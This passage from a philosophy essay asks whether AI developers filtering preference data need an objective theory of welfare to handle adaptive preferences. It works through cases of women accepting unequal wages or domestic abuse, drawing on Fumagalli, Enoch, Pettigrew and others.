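This claim is objective in the sense that it is supposed to hold whether or not Jayamma agrees with it, as an objectivist might point out. But it is not an objective standard of welfare, because it does not say that anything is good for her whether or not she would want it. If the first sense were enough, every theory of welfare would count as objective. It would then be true by definition that every filter depends on an objective standard, and a developer would learn nothing from that conclusion.

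### The dilemma for subjective filters

A subjectivist can discount Jayamma's acceptance only by imagining her with different information, reasoning or outlook. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes informed preferences, which people can form with accurate information and careful judgement, from ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Theories based on either kind also require some consistency, so that someone who prefers the dairy to the kiln and the kiln to no work also prefers the dairy to no work.

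A thin idealisation, which corrects only factual errors and contradictions, may change too little. Jayamma could know every wage at the kiln and rank her options consistently, yet still accept lower pay than the men. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note a similar limit in expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, which requires preferences to be consistent but does not determine which preferences are acceptable.

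A thick idealisation changes more. Suppose the developer works out what Jayamma would accept if she were convinced that her work was worth as much as a man's. She would reject the wage, but only because the developer built that conviction into the idealisation. Superson's test faces the same objection. Even "complete information" may be too thick. Fumagalli cites critics who call the idea "inescapably normative", and it would be normative if it included the moral claim that women are entitled to equal pay.

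The dilemma does not affect every case. Vasanti left her husband once she knew that her family would take her back, so one fact was enough to change her decision. That fact may not have changed her belief that beatings were part of a woman's lot.

Fumagalli defends the middle position, that information and consistency come in degrees and how much of each we should require may depend on the person and the choice. This avoids requiring people to know everything, which is impossible, but it lets a developer keep adding information until Jayamma rejects the wage. A developer who does this is relying on a view about the wage. The developer could avoid this by fixing the conditions before seeing any results. For example, every woman might get the local pay rates, the relevant law and a private conversation, and the filter would keep whatever she then preferred.

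Some women would probably go on accepting the lower wage. In step 3 this counts as a failure only on the assumption that their preference is distorted, which a subjectivist can deny. To answer the subjectivist, the objectivist has to persuade us that the wage is bad for these women as well as unfair to them. Many people will feel that it is bad for them, and that feeling is some evidence, though it may be hard to separate from the thought that the kiln's owner is treating them badly.

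### How subjectivists can answer

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argued in a talk at the University of Michigan that the central idea of subjectivism calls for idealising people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right, subjectivists have a reason to idealise besides avoiding embarrassing results, which critics may suspect is their only motive. A developer could then correct Jayamma's attitudes for a reason independent of the result, though the correction might not change her view of the wage.

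*Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues instead that replacing people's adapted attitudes with idealised ones is a mistake. According to the paper, a subjectivist who relies on actual attitudes can still explain why an oppressed person's well-being is not limited to getting what they have adapted to want. The women of Andhra Pradesh suggest one such explanation, since their later gladness at the improvements was an actual attitude. But a developer who relied on later gladness alone would also have to approve of turning Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist.

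Pallies (2025) defends hedonic subjectivism, the view that things people take pleasure in are good for them and things they take displeasure in are bad for them, in a way that goes beyond the value of the feeling itself. Vasanti found the beatings painful and bad, so on this view they were bad for her all along, whatever she thought a wife had to put up with. The developer doesn't need a list of goods or a guess about what an idealised Vasanti would want. A system built this way would have to learn what people mind as well as what they choose. It would do less for Jayamma, who as far as we know did not mind the wage.

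Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, doubts that a preference-based theory of welfare can make good use of a preference's history. If preferences are like itches, their history makes no difference, because an itch gives you a reason to scratch however you got it. If preferences are responses to reasons, their history may matter, but then the theory already contains objective elements, and its advantage over an openly objective theory is unclear. This is a serious problem for a subjectivist who wants to discount preferences because of their origins, but less so for one who simply counts Vasanti's displeasure at being beaten.

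### Whether a preference's history is enough

Step 4 concerns tests such as Elster's and Colburn's, which judge a preference by how it formed. Enoch suggests another way adaptation can go wrong. A teenager wants above all to compose great music, learns that she lacks the talent, and chooses philosophy. If she still thinks composing would have been better, she has taken her second choice. Her preference becomes adaptive if she convinces herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer.

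She has changed her mind because it hurts to want the impossible, not because she has learned anything to suggest that philosophy is more worthwhile or composing less so. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered you money to believe it, which gives you a reason to hold the belief but no evidence that it is true.

A filter based on this fault would discount the teenager's love of philosophy, even though adapting may have been her best option. The test detects adaptation without showing whether it is harmful, which supports step 4. Enoch also denies that this kind of irrationality makes a preference any less the person's own.

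### A standard of injustice

Enoch's main proposal challenges the argument more directly because it separates preferences by whether injustice shaped them. His central example is a woman in a highly conservative society who starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She fully approves of this preference and has no deeper desire that conflicts with it. Enoch thinks her approval may only show how deep the oppression goes.

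The content of a preference also doesn't determine whether it is the person's own. Another woman might go hungry out of love, in a society where nobody expected it of her, and the choice could be fully her own. Enoch also thinks a morally neutral account of how the preference formed is not enough, because coercion and manipulation are hard to define without moral terms, and deeply oppressed people may not have experienced either.

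According to Enoch, a preference is less than fully autonomous if conditions that violated the person's own rights shaped it in the appropriate way. The more serious the injustice and the larger its role, the less autonomous the preference. The "appropriate way" condition excludes cases like that of a kidnapped man who learns to love the piano because there happened to be one in the room. The injustice of his captivity has little to do with why he loves it. People can also later make a preference shaped by injustice their own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

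This standard and a welfare standard would both discount the starving woman's preference, but they give different results in other cases. Suppose a drought that nobody caused or could have relieved leaves a farmer so used to hunger that he no longer wants more food. If no injustice shaped his preference and he has no conflicting desires, the preference may be fully autonomous on Enoch's account. A welfare standard that lists nutrition as a good would still discount it.

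In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) describes the opposite kind of case. A gay man who prizes self-sufficiency lives in a violently homophobic society. He cannot overcome the oppression alone, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists, and he eventually prefers working with others even to succeeding by himself. Oppression shaped this preference, but it seems to be his own, and it gives his life meaning. Enoch could answer that the man has made the preference his own, which is plausible because he knows exactly why he joined. But then a developer could no longer discount a preference solely because its origin is unjust.

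Pettigrew also sees a threat of circularity. A society might offer women caring roles and men roles that reward self-interest, and each group might come to want the roles it is offered, so that everybody gets what they want. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether its members' preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's account, whether they are adaptive in that way depends on whether the society is oppressive.

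A theory of rights can avoid the circularity if it does not measure injustice by how satisfied people are. Enoch accepts that a full account needs a substantive theory of injustice, but thinks we can often rely on clear cases, such as violence in marriage. The division of caring work in Pettigrew's imagined society is less clear, and a developer would meet many unclear cases like it.

In a later essay for the Blog of the APA, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), Pettigrew puts more weight on how injustice affects preferences. In one example, Holt never wanted children but has one under unjust pressure from society and a partner. While caring for the child, Holt comes to see a game that once seemed dull as a way to bond, and begins to value being a parent. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, the consent is fully effective.

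He contrasts Holt with someone who learns to want nothing for themselves because their family punished them whenever they wanted something. He also describes a patient who chooses risky surgery after absorbing, from every film, lesson and conversation, the idea that only productive lives have value. Threats leave people little room to decide what to want, while a one-sided upbringing may leave them that room but give them few other ways of thinking. Holt had both the room and other ways of thinking, because close attention to the child left Holt free to reach a different view.

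If Jayamma accepted her wage because she had never heard anyone question it, her acceptance resembles the patient's. A woman who came to love the work at the kiln by doing it resembles Holt, but an ordinary preference dataset would not distinguish the two cases.

### Whether a standard of injustice leads back to welfare

Step 5 is false as stated, because a developer can appeal to injustice. The objectivist can reply that this new standard depends on welfare. Enoch's view that an autonomous life is better, other things being equal, gives this reply some support. The starving woman's choice lacks the value of autonomy, even though she makes it herself. This view puts autonomy on an objective list, but doesn't commit anyone to the other items.

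A developer could leave this part out and use injustice only to decide how much authority a preference has. Terlazzo (2015) distinguishes accounts of adaptive preferences that belong to a theory of well-being from political accounts, which aim to reduce oppression and marginalisation. On a political account, Jayamma's acceptance of her wage should not help her employer justify it, whether or not equal pay would improve her life. Pettigrew leaves open whether the preferences Enoch identifies are also those whose satisfaction adds nothing to a person's well-being.

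Whether the developer needs a theory of welfare then depends on why the lower wage is unjust. The developer needs an account of Jayamma's interests if the wage is unjust because it damages them, but not if it is unjust because people who do the same work have a right to the same pay. In both cases, the standard cannot depend on the approval of people whose sense of justice has adapted to unequal conditions.

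### Objective goods as evidence

A filter can also use objective goods without assuming that welfare consists of them. On an objective-list theory, being well fed is part of what makes a life go well. A subjectivist can instead treat hunger as a reason to re-examine a preference, because most people who know their options and have nothing to fear want enough to eat.

In an invented example, a system has recorded one choice from each of 1,000 people, and 100 of those choices leave the person short of food. Given privacy and good information, 60 of those 100 people would choose differently, compared with 45 of the other 900. If the developer can hold only 100 follow-up conversations, talking to the people short of food will find 60 choices that people would change, while talking to 100 people picked at random will find about 10. A measure of nutrition could therefore make a subjective filter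 far more efficient.

The two theories disagree about the remaining 40, who are hungry and confirm their choice. A subjectivist who trusts the conversations will keep these preferences in the data. An objectivist can respect the choices but will not treat them as evidence that hunger is good for these people. So developers who agree to monitor health, safety and education may still hold different theories of welfare.

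Fumagalli describes an "evidential account", on which people's preferences are reliable signs of what is good for them if they seek their own benefit and judge it well. An objectivist could accept this account and use most preferences as evidence about welfare. Deprivation would then be a reason to doubt that people meet these two conditions, because Vasanti, for example, had learned to put up with harm, and the starving woman puts her husband's plate before her own.

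### Objective welfare without moral realism

Whether welfare is objective is a separate question from whether there are moral facts, although people sometimes resist objective lists because they doubt that such facts exist. A moral realist, who believes in moral facts, may hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. An anti-realist may hold that health is good even for people who don't care about it, and regard this as their own commitment rather than a moral fact. Enoch is a moral realist, but a developer could adopt the condition about injustice without being one.

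Gabriel thinks the debate about moral facts has limited significance for AI, because in practice developers would align a system with some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself. Those beliefs may track facts about value, if such facts exist.

An objective list can also be distorted, because the people who write it are influenced by their own circumstances. Nussbaum gave property little space on her list until women in India objected. Authors who had grown up near the kiln might have left out fair treatment at work without noticing. If a language model then applies the list, its training text also affects what it counts as safe or healthy.

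An objective list is not a relative standard, even if the people who write it get their views from their society. A doctor's belief that a leg is broken comes from training and may be wrong, but it is about the leg. If a relative standard is based on what the neighbours approve of, and they all approve of a husband beating his wife, the beatings meet the standard. If the people writing an objective list leave out bodily integrity because they share the neighbours' view, an objectivist can say that they have made a mistake, which they could discover by looking at the injuries or listening to women who had left. Subjective filters are no safer from their designers' mistakes, since somebody has to choose the information people receive and decide when they have reflected enough.

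### Vasanti's case under each filter

Two things in Vasanti's case could enter a dataset: her decision to stay with her husband, and her belief that wives have to put up with beatings. The filters treat them differently:

| Filter | Her decision to stay | Her belief about beatings | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | Kept | Trust in what she chooses and says |
| Informed preference | Dropped, because she left once she knew her family would take her back | Kept, unless moral claims count as information | A limit on what counts as information |
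| Hidden causes (Colburn) | Kept, if she knew that she stayed because she depended on him | Dropped, if she could not hold it knowing where it came from | The history of the belief |
| Local custom | Kept | Kept | A choice of community |
| Role of a good assistant | Left to her, with information about other options | Open to discussion | An account of a good assistant |
| Agreement on human rights | Kept while she has no safe way out | Dropped | A reason to rely on that agreement |
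| List of capabilities | Left to her, but not as evidence that the marriage was acceptable | Dropped | A list and its thresholds |
| Injustice (Enoch) | Kept, if she was choosing the best of bad options | Dropped, unless she has made it her own | A theory of injustice |

Only the list of capabilities requires the developer to say what is good for Vasanti regardless of what she wants. But several of the other filters would also lead an assistant to tell her that her family would take her back.

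They would disagree more if she had known this all along and had stayed because she thought a wife's place was with her husband. A filter for informed preferences would probably keep her decision. A filter for injustice would discount it if the belief that kept her there came from an unjust upbringing. A developer using a list of capabilities would leave her free to stay but still count the marriage as bad for her. A subjectivist could agree that it was bad for her in one respect, because she still minded being beaten.
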